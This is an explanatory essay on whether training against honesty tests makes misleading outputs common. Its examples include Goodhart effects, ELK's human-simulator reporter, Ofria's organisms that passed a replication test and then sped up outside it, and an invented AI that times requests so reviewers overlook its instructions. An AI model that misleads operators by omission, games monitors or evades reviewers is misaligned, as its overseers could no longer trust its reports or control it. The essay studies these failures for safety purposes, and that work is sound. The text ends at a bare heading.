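# How training pressure can turn accidental satisfaction of honesty and harm definitions into regular exploitation

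## How a definition of deception can be met by accident

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from large amounts of text, and their developers want what they write to be honest. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out what Anthropic wants from its model Claude, the company writes that Claude should be exceptionally helpful while also being honest. Training can't use that goal directly, because it works by moving a model in small steps toward outputs with higher scores. Developers therefore have to turn "honest" into a score, usually by replacing the word with conditions that a program, or a person with a checklist, can test.

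A specification is a set of measurable conditions that stands in for honesty, deception or harm. Its intended property is what those conditions stand in for, such as a report not misleading its reader. Occasionally, an output meets every condition by chance but still lacks the intended property. Such accidents may be very rare when the developer writes the specification, but researchers disagree about whether they stay rare once the developer starts to train on it.

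### What developers do with a definition

A specification can serve as a training target. The model writes many outputs, a program scores them against the conditions, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. A specification can also serve as a monitor that checks the model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity and flags whatever looks wrong. An engineer may then read the transcript, or the system may block the reply, neither of which changes the model. But if the flags affect the training score, the monitor has become a training target too, whether or not anyone planned it.

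Many honesty monitors are lie detectors, which are classifiers that score how deceptive a model's response is. Their input is usually the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. Engineers rate a lie detector by its true positive rate, the share of deceptive responses it flags. A detector with a true positive rate of 90 percent misses one deceptive response in ten.

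Tests of this kind don't cover everything a company promises, and developers train on the part that can be measured. OpenAI notes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that its document of intended model behaviour also includes public commitments about training intent and deployment, which go beyond anything directly measurable in the model.

Deception is hard to measure because the ordinary notion depends on mental states. To deceive people is, roughly, to try to make them believe something one does not believe oneself, and nobody has settled what it would mean for a language model to try or to believe. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) therefore leaves intent out and defines deception as misrepresentation that causes some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) keeps both intent and belief and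 proposes a separate mathematical measure for each. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) uses features of the output, which must misrepresent reality, appear strategically misleading, and fail to acknowledge uncertainty or information that the model has received. There is some evidence that the choice of measure matters. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure called "belief misalignment" and reports that it tracks human judgments of deception more closely than four earlier metrics did.

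People struggle to apply a definition of deception even when they have one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that it can be unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character deceives anyone, and whether a prompt has made a model lie or only changed what it believes. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report that of 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games, 39 percent gave no formal definition of deception.

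### Ward and colleagues' definition

A definition with unusually clear conditions comes from Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*. They start from a formula by the philosopher Thomas Carson, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one does not believe to be true. Take a signaller S, a target T and a proposition p. On Carson's formula S deceives T about p if S intentionally causes T to believe p, p is false, and S does not believe p. In the formal version T's decision takes the place of T's belief in the clause about intention, and the conditions are these:

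1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes p, and p is false.
3. S does not believe p.

Ward and colleagues define belief and intention in terms of behaviour, so they don't have to decide whether an AI system has a mind. An agent believes p if it acts as though it knew p to be true and would have acted differently if it had known p to be false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, meaning that it would have acted differently if the effect had already been in place.

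A small war game illustrates the definition. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before choosing whether to attack. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T gets 1 point for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy), S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S does better by bluffing, because defending brings it 2 points, while retreating prompts an attack and brings it only 1.

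Consider a round in which S is weak, and let p be the proposition that S is strong. T holds off, as it would if it could see that S was strong, and it would attack if it could see that S was weak. So T believes p, and p is false. S intends T to hold off, because if T were going to hold off anyway, S would retreat and collect 3 points instead of 2. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not depend on p, and by the definition S does not believe p. All the conditions hold, so S has deceived T.

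That last step is a little odd. An onlooker would say that S knows it is weak, but under the definition all that matters is that S's behaviour does not vary with that fact. The mismatch comes from relying on behaviour, and Ward and colleagues concede that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour at all.

The conditions exclude some innocent mistakes. If a tennis umpire sincerely calls a ball in when it was out, the player forms a false belief that the umpire intended, but this isn't deception because the umpire believes it too. If one submarine honestly signals a minefield's position to another and noise garbles the message, this isn't deception either, because the sender never intended the receiving crew's false belief.

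Since the conditions refer only to behaviour, a program can test them. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, wrote such a program and used it as a shield, a monitor that steps in during training. Whenever the training procedure found a better-scoring policy for S, the program checked every possible setting of the game for one in which all the conditions for deception held. If it found one, the procedure kept its last safe policy. In the war game, S learned to bluff without the shield and learned the best honest policy with it. A cruder method, which cuts S's influence on T during training, also kept S honest in that game. But in another game, where S can earn points only by influencing T's decision, this method left S with nothing to learn. A precise definition is therefore attractive because it lets the developer forbid deception without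 restricting other communication.

The result depends on the size of the games, though. Sahbane and colleagues point out that the best policies are easy to find without any training, and that checking every setting might become intractable in larger problems. A model that writes reports in English has no list of settings that a program could check, so its developer has to test samples against conditions that only approximate the definition.

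### Gettier's coincidence

Philosophers have found the same kind of problem in the definition of knowledge. Many found it natural to say that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that a person can meet all three conditions and still not have knowledge.

Smith has strong evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where another friend, Brown, is, but he picks a city at random and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. The conclusion follows from what Smith has good reason to believe, so he is justified in believing it. But Jones does not own a Ford and is driving a rented car, while Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith therefore has a justified, true belief that is not knowledge. The philosopher John Turri describes a recipe for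 such cases, which he credits to Linda Zagzebski: start with a justified belief, add bad luck that would normally make it false, then add good luck that cancels the bad.

In Gettier's text, Smith writes down three such sentences, naming Boston, Barcelona and Brest-Litovsk, and one of them happens to be true. Suppose he had written ten thousand, each naming a different town, and a friend had thrown away all the false ones. Nobody would call it a coincidence that a true one was left. This matters for machine learning because a result that would be lucky in a single try is to be expected from a large enough search followed by a filter.

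The formal conditions for deception leave room for the same sort of luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) retells a case in which Michael, who has no view at all about whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is. The bridge is dangerous, and on Carson's account Michael has deceived her. Now change the story. Michael says nothing about the bridge. He offers Gertrude money to carry a parcel across it, which he would not do if she were going anyway, and Gertrude has already concluded from an old map that the bridge is safe. Michael intends her decision, she believes something false, and he does not believe it. To the letter, every condition holds. Yet Michael has deceived nobody, since Gertrude got her false belief from the map. (Ward and colleagues do gloss their condition on T's belief as saying that T "is in fact caused"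 to have it, and one could write a cause into the condition, a repair of the kind that epistemologists tried on knowledge.)

People who label model transcripts encounter such accidents often enough to plan for them. Under the labelling instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), deception does not include ordinary errors of fact or reasoning, harmful advice given openly, a deceptive plan that the model considers and then drops, or an accidental mismatch between the model's reasoning and its answer.

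In Michael's case, accidentally meeting the definition leads to a false accusation. A developer who trains for honesty has more reason to worry about the opposite case, in which an output passes every test for honesty but still misleads. An output or policy is a genuine satisfier if it meets the specification because it has the intended property, and a coincidental satisfier if it meets every condition but lacks that property.

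A single counterexample matters more to a philosopher than to a developer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a proper analysis of knowledge should at least be a necessary truth, so one imaginable case is enough to refute it. A developer doesn't need a test for honesty to hold in every imaginable case, and most would be delighted with one that went wrong once in ten thousand outputs. Nearly any list of conditions has some cases that meet it by coincidence, so it is easy to show that such cases exist but harder to determine how often they occur. That frequency can change when the developer begins to use the list.

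### An invented example

The following case is made up, and so are its numbers. A water utility has a language model write a weekly report on a pumping station. The model works from the maintenance records, and a manager reads the report to decide what to repair. The utility's engineers count a report as honest if it passes these tests:

- its statements match what a probe reads as the model's belief (a probe is a small classifier on the model's activations);
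- its statements match the records that an auditor checks;
- the manager, having read it, can answer a fixed set of questions about the station.

The probe is meant to catch statements that the model itself represents as false. The auditor finds sincere mistakes and inventions, and the questions weed out reports that are true but too vague to use. Together, the three tests cover much of Ward and colleagues' definition: what the writer believes, what is true, and what the reader comes to believe. None of them checks for intention, because the engineers want the manager not to come away misled, whether or not the model meant to mislead.

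The station also had a backup pump until technicians removed it in March. One week, the report describes the main pump accurately and in useful detail but doesn't mention the backup. No question on the list covers the backup, because whoever wrote the list assumed it was there. The manager reads the report, answers every question correctly, and still wrongly believes that the station could keep working if the main pump failed. The report passes all the tests even though it has misled the manager about a failure that might flood a street.

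Philosophers disagree about whether an omission can be deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying and deception describes the view that hiding a truth from people merely keeps them ignorant, as well as Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's view that one can deceive by letting someone keep a false belief. The manager holds a false belief about the backup, which is worse than ignorance, and the report gave her no reason to drop it. Under either view, the report lacks the intended property, which is that she is not misled. A language model could plausibly mislead with true sentences. Starace and colleagues cite work by Dogra and others in which models used strategic phrasing to change how readers would interpret legislation while keeping every statement literally accurate.

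Before the utility trains the model on these tests, 2,000 of every 10,000 reports pass and inform the manager properly (genuine satisfiers), 1 passes but misleads her (a coincidental satisfier), and the other 7,999 fail at least one test. If the utility used the tests only to screen out failures, about one in every 2,001 reports that reached her would mislead her. If she received one report a week, that would happen about once every 38 years.

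### How far training moves a model

Those percentages describe the model before training. Given a set of records, the model has some probability of writing each possible report, and this distribution over reports is called the base policy.

Optimization pressure is how far selection or training moves the outputs toward high scores. The utility could apply a little by having the model write two reports each week and sending the manager the one that scores higher. It could apply more by having the model write a thousand and sending the one that scores highest. It could also use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a batch of reports, adjusts the model to make the high-scoring ones more probable, and repeats the process with the adjusted model. After thousands of rounds, the model may regularly produce reports that the base policy would have produced at most once in a million attempts.

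Researchers commonly measure the distance between the trained policy and the base policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each report the trained model writes, they divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the base policy, then take the logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the trained model's reports. It is zero if training has changed nothing. The unit is the bit for logarithms to base 2 and the nat for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the base policy's reports and keeping the rest in their old proportions gives a divergence of exactly one bit.

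KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from its base policy, but not in which direction. A model that has shifted toward thorough reports may have the same KL divergence from the base policy as one that has shifted toward reports with convenient gaps. Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the training score, and this penalty would discourage both shifts equally.

One established name for what could go wrong is the Goodhart effect, in which the link between a measure and what it is meant to measure weakens when somebody optimizes the measure. The corresponding term for AI systems is specification gaming. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses it for cases where a flawed specification leads to misbehaviour, such as a reward that gives the system incentives at odds with its designers' wishes. The paper describes specification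 gaming as very common, with examples across many types of system. But we can't infer from this what will happen to one particular kind of accident, which starts out at one report in 10,000, alongside 2,000 good ones.

Suppose the utility now makes the three tests its training target. The share of reports that pass will rise from 20 percent, perhaps to nearly all of them. If the mix of passing reports stays the same, misleading reports will go from 0.01 percent of the total to about 0.05 percent, and the manager will hardly notice. But a report that omits the backup pump scores as well on the tests as a thorough one, so training could change the mix, and the share of misleading reports may not stay that low.

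## The case that training will seek out the accidental cases

The pumping-station report that didn't mention the missing backup pump passed the utility's three tests by luck. Some researchers expect training to make such passes regular, because optimizing for a measure that is even slightly wrong favors outputs that exploit the error. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model representing its reports as misleading.

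### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The conditions in a specification usually accompany the intended property, but they don't guarantee it.
2. The model can produce outputs that meet the conditions without having the property.
3. Some of these outputs earn reward that genuine satisfiers don't earn.
4. Training can come across such outputs and make them more likely.

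If all of this is true, coincidental satisfiers will become more common as training goes on, at the expense of the genuine ones.

The backup pump illustrates the first two premises, and few people would dispute them. The fourth depends partly on how many reports training samples. If one report in 10,000 passes the tests and misleads the manager, a training run that samples a million reports will include about a hundred such reports. Training can't directly reinforce a case that never comes up, although it may reinforce milder versions that lead towards it.

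The argument depends most on the third premise. If the utility rewards a report only for passing, candid and misleading reports earn the same, and their proportions may well stay as they were. Now suppose managers also rate the reports, their ratings count towards the reward, and they tend to mark down reports that call for expensive repairs. A report that leaves out the backup pump still passes, and it gets a better rating than a candid one. Each round of training makes such reports more common relative to candid ones, and the next round starts from that higher share. The number of rounds it takes for them to become common depends on the size of their advantage and their starting share.

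Training can also favor a loophole because it is easier to find than the intended behavior. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from experiments in which programs or simulated creatures reproduce with random changes, and the number of offspring each has depends on a numerical score. In one, researchers used a program-repair system called GenProg on faulty sorting software. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests only checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. In another experiment, one candidate program happened to delete the files that held the correct answers, and the tests then gave perfect scores to it and all the other candidates.

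People passed on these anecdotes because they were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often such things happen. One of them also suggests a limit on what a search will find. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots to drive towards a light, and many of the robots spun their way there instead of steering in the textbook manner. The experimenters found that the settings that produce spinning take up a very large part of the search space, while the textbook settings take up a tiny part. The result of a search depends on how much of the space each solution takes up as well as on how well it scores, and the utility's misleading reports start out taking up very little.

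### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for what happens when a powerful search optimizes an imperfect measure. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the technical explainer site Arbital, explains the concept by starting with auctions.

Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus or minus a random error. No bidder is biased, but the winner is probably someone who bid too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse with more bidders. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $2, the highest of ten bids averages about $13, and the highest of a hundred about $15.

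The optimizer's curse extends this to any choice among estimates. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others each lose $20, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate gets one of the losing actions about nine times in ten. Choosing the highest estimate therefore tends to favor the options whose estimates are least reliable.

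Goodhart's curse is the same effect applied to what people want from an AI system. When a score stands in for the true value of an outcome, pushing the score up favours outcomes that are valuable, but also outcomes whose value the score overstates. Arbital argues that this happens even if the system doesn't compare options one by one, because a procedure that adjusts a model in small steps still implicitly selects from a large space of options and will follow upward errors in the score as readily as real improvements. A more capable system covers more of that space and can find smaller errors.

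According to Arbital, having the system treat U as an estimate of V and refine it as it learns would not correct a wrong target, because learning only removes the system's uncertainty about the target its designers wrote down. Removing that uncertainty may even do harm when the target is wrong, since a system that was cautious while unsure will act once it is sure. Even if the utility bought a far more accurate probe, the questions would still not cover the backup pump.

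According to Arbital, the argument is incomplete because nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies. In some cases it does little damage. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the mathematics of AI alignment, pointed out that if X and Y follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, picking the highest Y remains the best way to get a high X. With a correlation of 0.8, a case 4 standard deviations above average on Y will on average be 3.2 above average on X, which is less than 4 but still an excellent result. Anyone who expects honesty training to go badly has to explain why its errors would be worse than these.

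### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four Goodhart effects, which Garrabrant had introduced in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M. The regulator admits only the cases where M reaches a threshold, much as the utility accepts only reports that pass.

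In the regressional effect, M equals G plus random error, so a high M usually comes from a high G and some luck. If G and the error are both normally distributed with the same spread, luck accounts on average for half of any unusually high score. Every imperfect metric has this problem, including the utility's tests. But *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls it by far the most benign of the four effects, because the case with the highest M still has the highest expected G. The effect explains why some passing reports mislead the manager, but it gives no reason to think that harder selection would leave her worse informed.

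The extremal effect is more serious. Selection on M reaches cases so unlike the ordinary ones that the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. In Garrabrant's mathematical version, goal and metric are positively correlated, but only points inside a large circle are possible. If one samples a few points and picks the one with the highest metric, its goal value tends to be high too. As the number of samples grows, the pick moves towards the outermost point of the circle in the direction of the metric, where the goal value is only average. Moderate pressure therefore raises the goal value, but extreme pressure removes the gain. This applies directly to the utility, whose engineers fitted the probe and wrote the questions using the base policy's reports. Training may move the model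 to reports that the base policy would hardly ever have written, and nobody has checked whether the tests work on those.

In the causal effect, someone raises the metric without advancing the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades instead of teaching. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, this can't happen if one only picks among existing cases by their score, so the utility would avoid it if it only filtered finished reports. But training changes the model that writes the reports. A manager who understands the station can answer the fixed questions, but so can a manager whose report simply spells out the answers. Garrabrant wrote that he couldn't think of a good AI example. Training against a probe looks like a plausible one, because an update could shift the activations that the probe reads without making the report less misleading.

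The adversarial effect requires a second agent with its own goals. In the (possibly untrue) story that Manheim and Garrabrant retell, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras for the money. The AI example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* is a system that does what people want during training only because it isn't yet powerful enough to do otherwise. Such a system would need its own aims and some knowledge of how its developers test it. The extremal and causal effects alone can support the claim that training makes accidents common, even for a model with neither.

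### Deep deceptiveness

According to an argument known as deep deceptiveness, training against deception itself wouldn't be enough to prevent this, even if the developer penalized every deceptive output and every sign of deceptive planning in the activations. Whether misleading an operator helps with a task depends on the task and the operator, so when it does help, changing the model doesn't change that. Training can remove the forms of deception that the developer recognizes, but misleading the operator in some other way could still help with the task.

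Proponents illustrate this argument with an invented AI system that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. The laboratory's staff review long instructions, which causes delays, and sometimes reject them. Earlier training has taught the system to break off any line of thought about getting past reviewers. But it notices that long messages lead to delays and treats this as an engineering problem. When its attempts keep breaking off, it translates the problem into an abstract network of points and connections, a technique that has worked for it on routing problems and strategy games. A search through this network produces a schedule that has the system wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests first. The schedule happens to get the instructions past the reviewers when they are paying less attention.

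The system in the story never thinks about deceiving anyone, and each technique it uses is valuable for honest work, so a developer couldn't train the techniques away without crippling it. The story's author concedes that its details are unlikely and expects real cases to look stranger. The story contains no numbers and can't show how probable such a route is, but it gives a reason to believe the third premise, that the reward for misleading people survives the removal of any particular way of doing so. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* draws a similar lesson. If training selects against deceptive thoughts but not against people being deceived, the trouble will come from cases where people are deceived without any deceptive thoughts.

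On this account, a developer has two ways to avoid the problem. One is to ensure that misleading people doesn't actually help the system with anything it is trying to do. The other is to ensure that the system never combines its techniques in a way that exploits the advantage of misleading people, which would require a far better understanding of the system's inner workings than applying a penalty in training does.

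One critic objected that the invented system is set up to fail because it applies all its intelligence to the biology and none to being honest. If it also had a strong desire for honesty that it endorsed on reflection, it would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead people and avoid them. Its growing ability would then support honesty as well as undermine it.

A defender of the argument replied that penalties are unlikely to produce such a desire, because "don't deceive" rules out a huge and ill-defined class of behaviour, whereas "invent this machine" is a fairly definite goal. Penalties based on simple detectors would instil something more like reflexes, which the system might well treat as obstacles if it later examined them. The critic saw no reason why the technical goal should always win, since an agent can stably want two things that compete. For example, an agent that values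 A and B according to log(A) + log(B) will divide its effort between them, because the value of a little more A rises without limit as A approaches zero. Another commenter added that models learned to write poetry even though nobody can define that precisely either. The defender answered that they learned it as a by-product of predicting text, and that it is hard to see what larger task would yield honesty in the same way.

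The critic conceded that penalizing deception was a bad plan, partly because a penalty for deceiving looks just like a penalty for getting caught, and that he knew of no procedure that would reliably produce the desire he had in mind. But he did not accept that failure was inevitable, and the exchange gives no good reason to think it is. The defender shows that penalties might create only reflexes, not that they always will.

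### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, gives a cleaner case of two policies that a specification doesn't distinguish. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, people judge the forecast video, and the system carries out whichever sequence they would like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, and the video would still look perfect.

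The predictor must in some sense represent the swap, or it couldn't forecast the video correctly. The natural remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can label answers reliably only in simple situations, where they can be confident about what happened, so the developer trains the reporter on those and hopes it will stay truthful in harder ones.

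Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple situations a person would believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ when the diamond is a fake and nobody could tell from the video. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the labelers made any mistakes, the human simulator would even have the lower loss, because it would reproduce them. This is another example of the third premise, and here the reward for the coincidental satisfier comes from errors in the labels.

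Better labels rule out some bad reporters but not all of them. The developer could have a trusted expert tamper with the vault and then write the labels. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera. The expert exploits one of them, and an observer who thinks of only a few others concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now loses points. But a reporter that imitates a very thorough observer, who checks all hundred, loses none, and it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another condition that fails in this way. A developer could reward a reporter for answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that an honest reporter must use that state. A bad reporter can also satisfy this condition by using the state as a source of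 random numbers to choose among the situations that a human observer would consider possible.

Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they don't claim it would be the human simulator. They still reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. They work through a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for a counterexample, and the builder starts again whenever the breaker finds one. They set this standard because they fear that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability could fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and no time to invent another. Testing ideas on paper is also quicker than waiting for experiments.

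A case counts as a counterexample only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. This includes a swapped diamond but excludes borderline tampering. The standard is still closer to how philosophers use counterexamples than to how developers do. It makes sense for someone who wants a guarantee that covers systems not yet built. For a developer who wants to know whether next month's model will write misleading reports, the two reporters support the first two premises but leave open how often training would produce the wrong reporter.

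### Ofria's organisms

Digital evolution provides a case in which the whole sequence took place. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, was studying how self-copying programs adapt when mutations are frequent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts how he tried to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could study their resistance to harmful mutations separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, placed the mutant in an isolated test environment, and measured how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

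Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to climb. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it. He changed the test so that its inputs had the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. That helped, but rates kept rising because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed such a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the speed-up afterwards. Ofria ended the problem by having the system track replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment and delete any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

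All four premises hold here. A low rate in the test usually went with a low rate outside it, but some mutants had a low rate only in the test. Those mutants left more offspring, and mutation kept producing new ones. None of them could plan, and as *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* notes, the system contained no deceptive thinking for a monitor to find.

The comparison with language models is imperfect in two ways. First, Ofria's organisms collected their reward outside the test, where nothing restrained them, whereas a language model's reward comes from a score that the developer designs. The third premise was therefore true of the organisms from the start, but it has to be shown for a model. Second, Ofria solved his problem by measuring what he cared about in the place where it mattered, whereas the utility cannot directly measure whether its manager has been misled.

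### Where the pressure comes from

In Ofria's experiment, selection came from his filter and the organisms' reproduction together. With a language model, selection can occur at several points, and a developer who prevents it at one may not prevent it at the others.

The most obvious source of pressure is the training update, and a run may involve many thousands of them. A monitor whose flags don't affect the score adds no pressure, but it doesn't relieve any either, because the managers' ratings still count toward it.

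A trained model can also search while it works, without any training update, by drafting several plans and keeping the one that seems most likely to succeed. The schedule for the biology laboratory came from such a search, and *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* points out that a system in use has a very long time to try one approach after another. If the search ends when an approach succeeds at the task, it may well end with a misleading one.

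Developers can also select for accidental cases when they choose which model to keep. Suppose the utility's engineers keep their lie detector out of training entirely, train twenty versions of the model, and discard every version that the detector flags. They have still selected for whatever gets past the detector, which may be honesty or may be a style of omission that the detector misses. Twenty runs amount to far less selection than thousands of updates, but the number of runs grows if the engineers change the setup and try again after each bad result. *Goodhart Taxonomy* implies that the causal effect plays no part here, since choosing a version doesn't change how it behaves. To guard against the luck that remains, it suggests choosing with one measure and judging the choice with a second whose errors are independent. The second measure stays reliable only until the engineers start using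 it to discard models.

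## The case that accidental cases can stay rare

The argument that training leads models to exploit loopholes starts from a gap between the utility's tests and what its manager needs to know. Someone can accept this gap and still doubt that training widens it. Some gaps never matter, and others matter only under more pressure than anyone applies. Even an incomplete test may leave the manager better informed than before. Most sceptics of the general argument think the damage depends on facts it leaves out, though they don't think tests for honesty are good.

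### A proxy that leaves something out

A well-known proof is less decisive against the sceptics than it first appears. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot that changes the world for her. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so past some point raising one feature means lowering another. Each feature also has a minimum value. The person can't write down everything she cares about, so she gives the robot a proxy, a score that depends on only some of the features.

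Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every feature the proxy ignores is at its minimum in that state. Suppose one of these features were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little without affecting the score, then spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy counts. That would raise the score, so the optimization could not have settled.

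Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The value of a state is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The service does best with 5 on each, for a total of 20. But the designers choose a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. They leave out well-being, which is extremely hard to measure, and diversity, which they could measure with some effort, as they do engagement. Maximizing the proxy brings revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and, if none of the four can go below zero, reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, the total rises for a while before it falls.

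The pumping-station reports seem to fit this model. No test covers the missing backup pump, and a sentence about it takes up space that could go to a question on the list. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the ignored features to their minimum values "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose that x and y can add up to at most 5, that the true value is x + 2y, and that the proxy counts only y. The robot sets y to 5 and x to its minimum of 0, which gives a true value of 10, the highest possible. Ignoring x does no harm here because each unit of x would replace a unit of y, which is worth twice as much.

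Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove harm in their second theorem by adding a condition called compactness. Roughly, it holds for a given level of value if changing the world far enough in any direction either takes more resources than are available or makes the world worse than that level. If it holds for every level, and at least one ignored feature has a low enough minimum, optimizing the proxy will eventually push the true value below any given level.

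### The same proxy from two starting points

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In his main example, the true value is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and a state is possible only if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Each extra unit of a feature takes twice the resources of the one before, so the best state splits resources evenly, with both features at about 3.32 and a true value of about 6.64. The proxy counts only x, and maximizing it raises x to about 4.25 and reduces y to zero, so the true value is only about 4.25.

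If the world starts with both features at 3, the true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with both at 2, the true value rises from 4 to 4.25. The proxy, constraint and final state are the same in both cases. Compactness also holds in both, but it doesn't distinguish them, because the theorem covers only what would happen if the floor were low enough. In the second case, the floor at zero stops the decline before the true value drops below its starting level of 4.

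The order in which the optimizer makes changes also matters. Suppose it uses up spare resources before it cuts y. If x and y both start at 3, it first raises x to about 3.58, which brings the total to 6.58. It then trades y for x, and when x reaches 4, y is down to 2 and the total is back at 6. Raising x by the last quarter of a unit uses up all the remaining y. If x and y both start at 2, the optimizer passes through the same point, but by then the total has risen from 4 to 6. A developer who stopped there would have lost none of the total in the first case and increased it in the second, which is the kind of result a KL divergence penalty is supposed to secure.

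Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes any scale of value with a lower limit. If no state can be worse than some level, then every feasible state is at least that good. Compactness disregards the floors, so those states extend downward without end, which the condition forbids. But proxies can fail even when value has a lower limit. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that maps every value to between 0 and 1. The states keep their order and the proxy still fails, but compactness no longer holds. This matters for honesty because a report can hardly do worse than mislead the manager about everything.

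Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state with the highest true value, at least one ignored feature is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** some ignored feature is above its floor at the start, and every affordable state that has this feature at its floor is worse than the start.

Under Minimal Balance, fully optimizing the proxy misses the best possible state, while under Actual Balance it ends somewhere worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from 3 and 3. Once y is zero, the total can't exceed 4.25, which is less than the starting total of 6 there but more than the starting total of 4 in the other case.

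Maximizing the true value instead of the proxy would gain about 2.4 in the example. If the burden of measuring the true value outweighed that gain, maximizing the proxy would be the better choice, even though it misses the best state.

Neth finds both conditions plausible for much of what people care about, and he considers the failure of proxies a robust problem. But his results concern optimization that runs to its end, and they don't show how quickly the damage arrives. Under Actual Balance, the outcome also depends on the base policy. A model that already writes candid, balanced reports has more to lose than one that writes vague reports full of invented claims. The second model might improve under the utility's tests even if training eventually removed everything the tests ignore.

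A result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also favours moderate training. If the proxy counts the features that currently add the most value per unit of resource, and the optimizer never lowers an ignored feature without using the resources this frees, then any small enough change that raises the proxy also raises the true value. But Neth points out that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, so they may not know which features to count.

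A developer also cannot rely on the proxy being nearly right, because a small error can cause complete failure, even though a large omission can be harmless. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that moves between states, one of which is its real goal and carries a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn much again. If the proxy also gives a small reward for an intermediate state on the way to the goal, the agent can earn more on average by staying there forever. Someone could easily make this mistake when scoring an AI system, because the intermediate state is valuable as a means to the goal.

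### When divergence is good news

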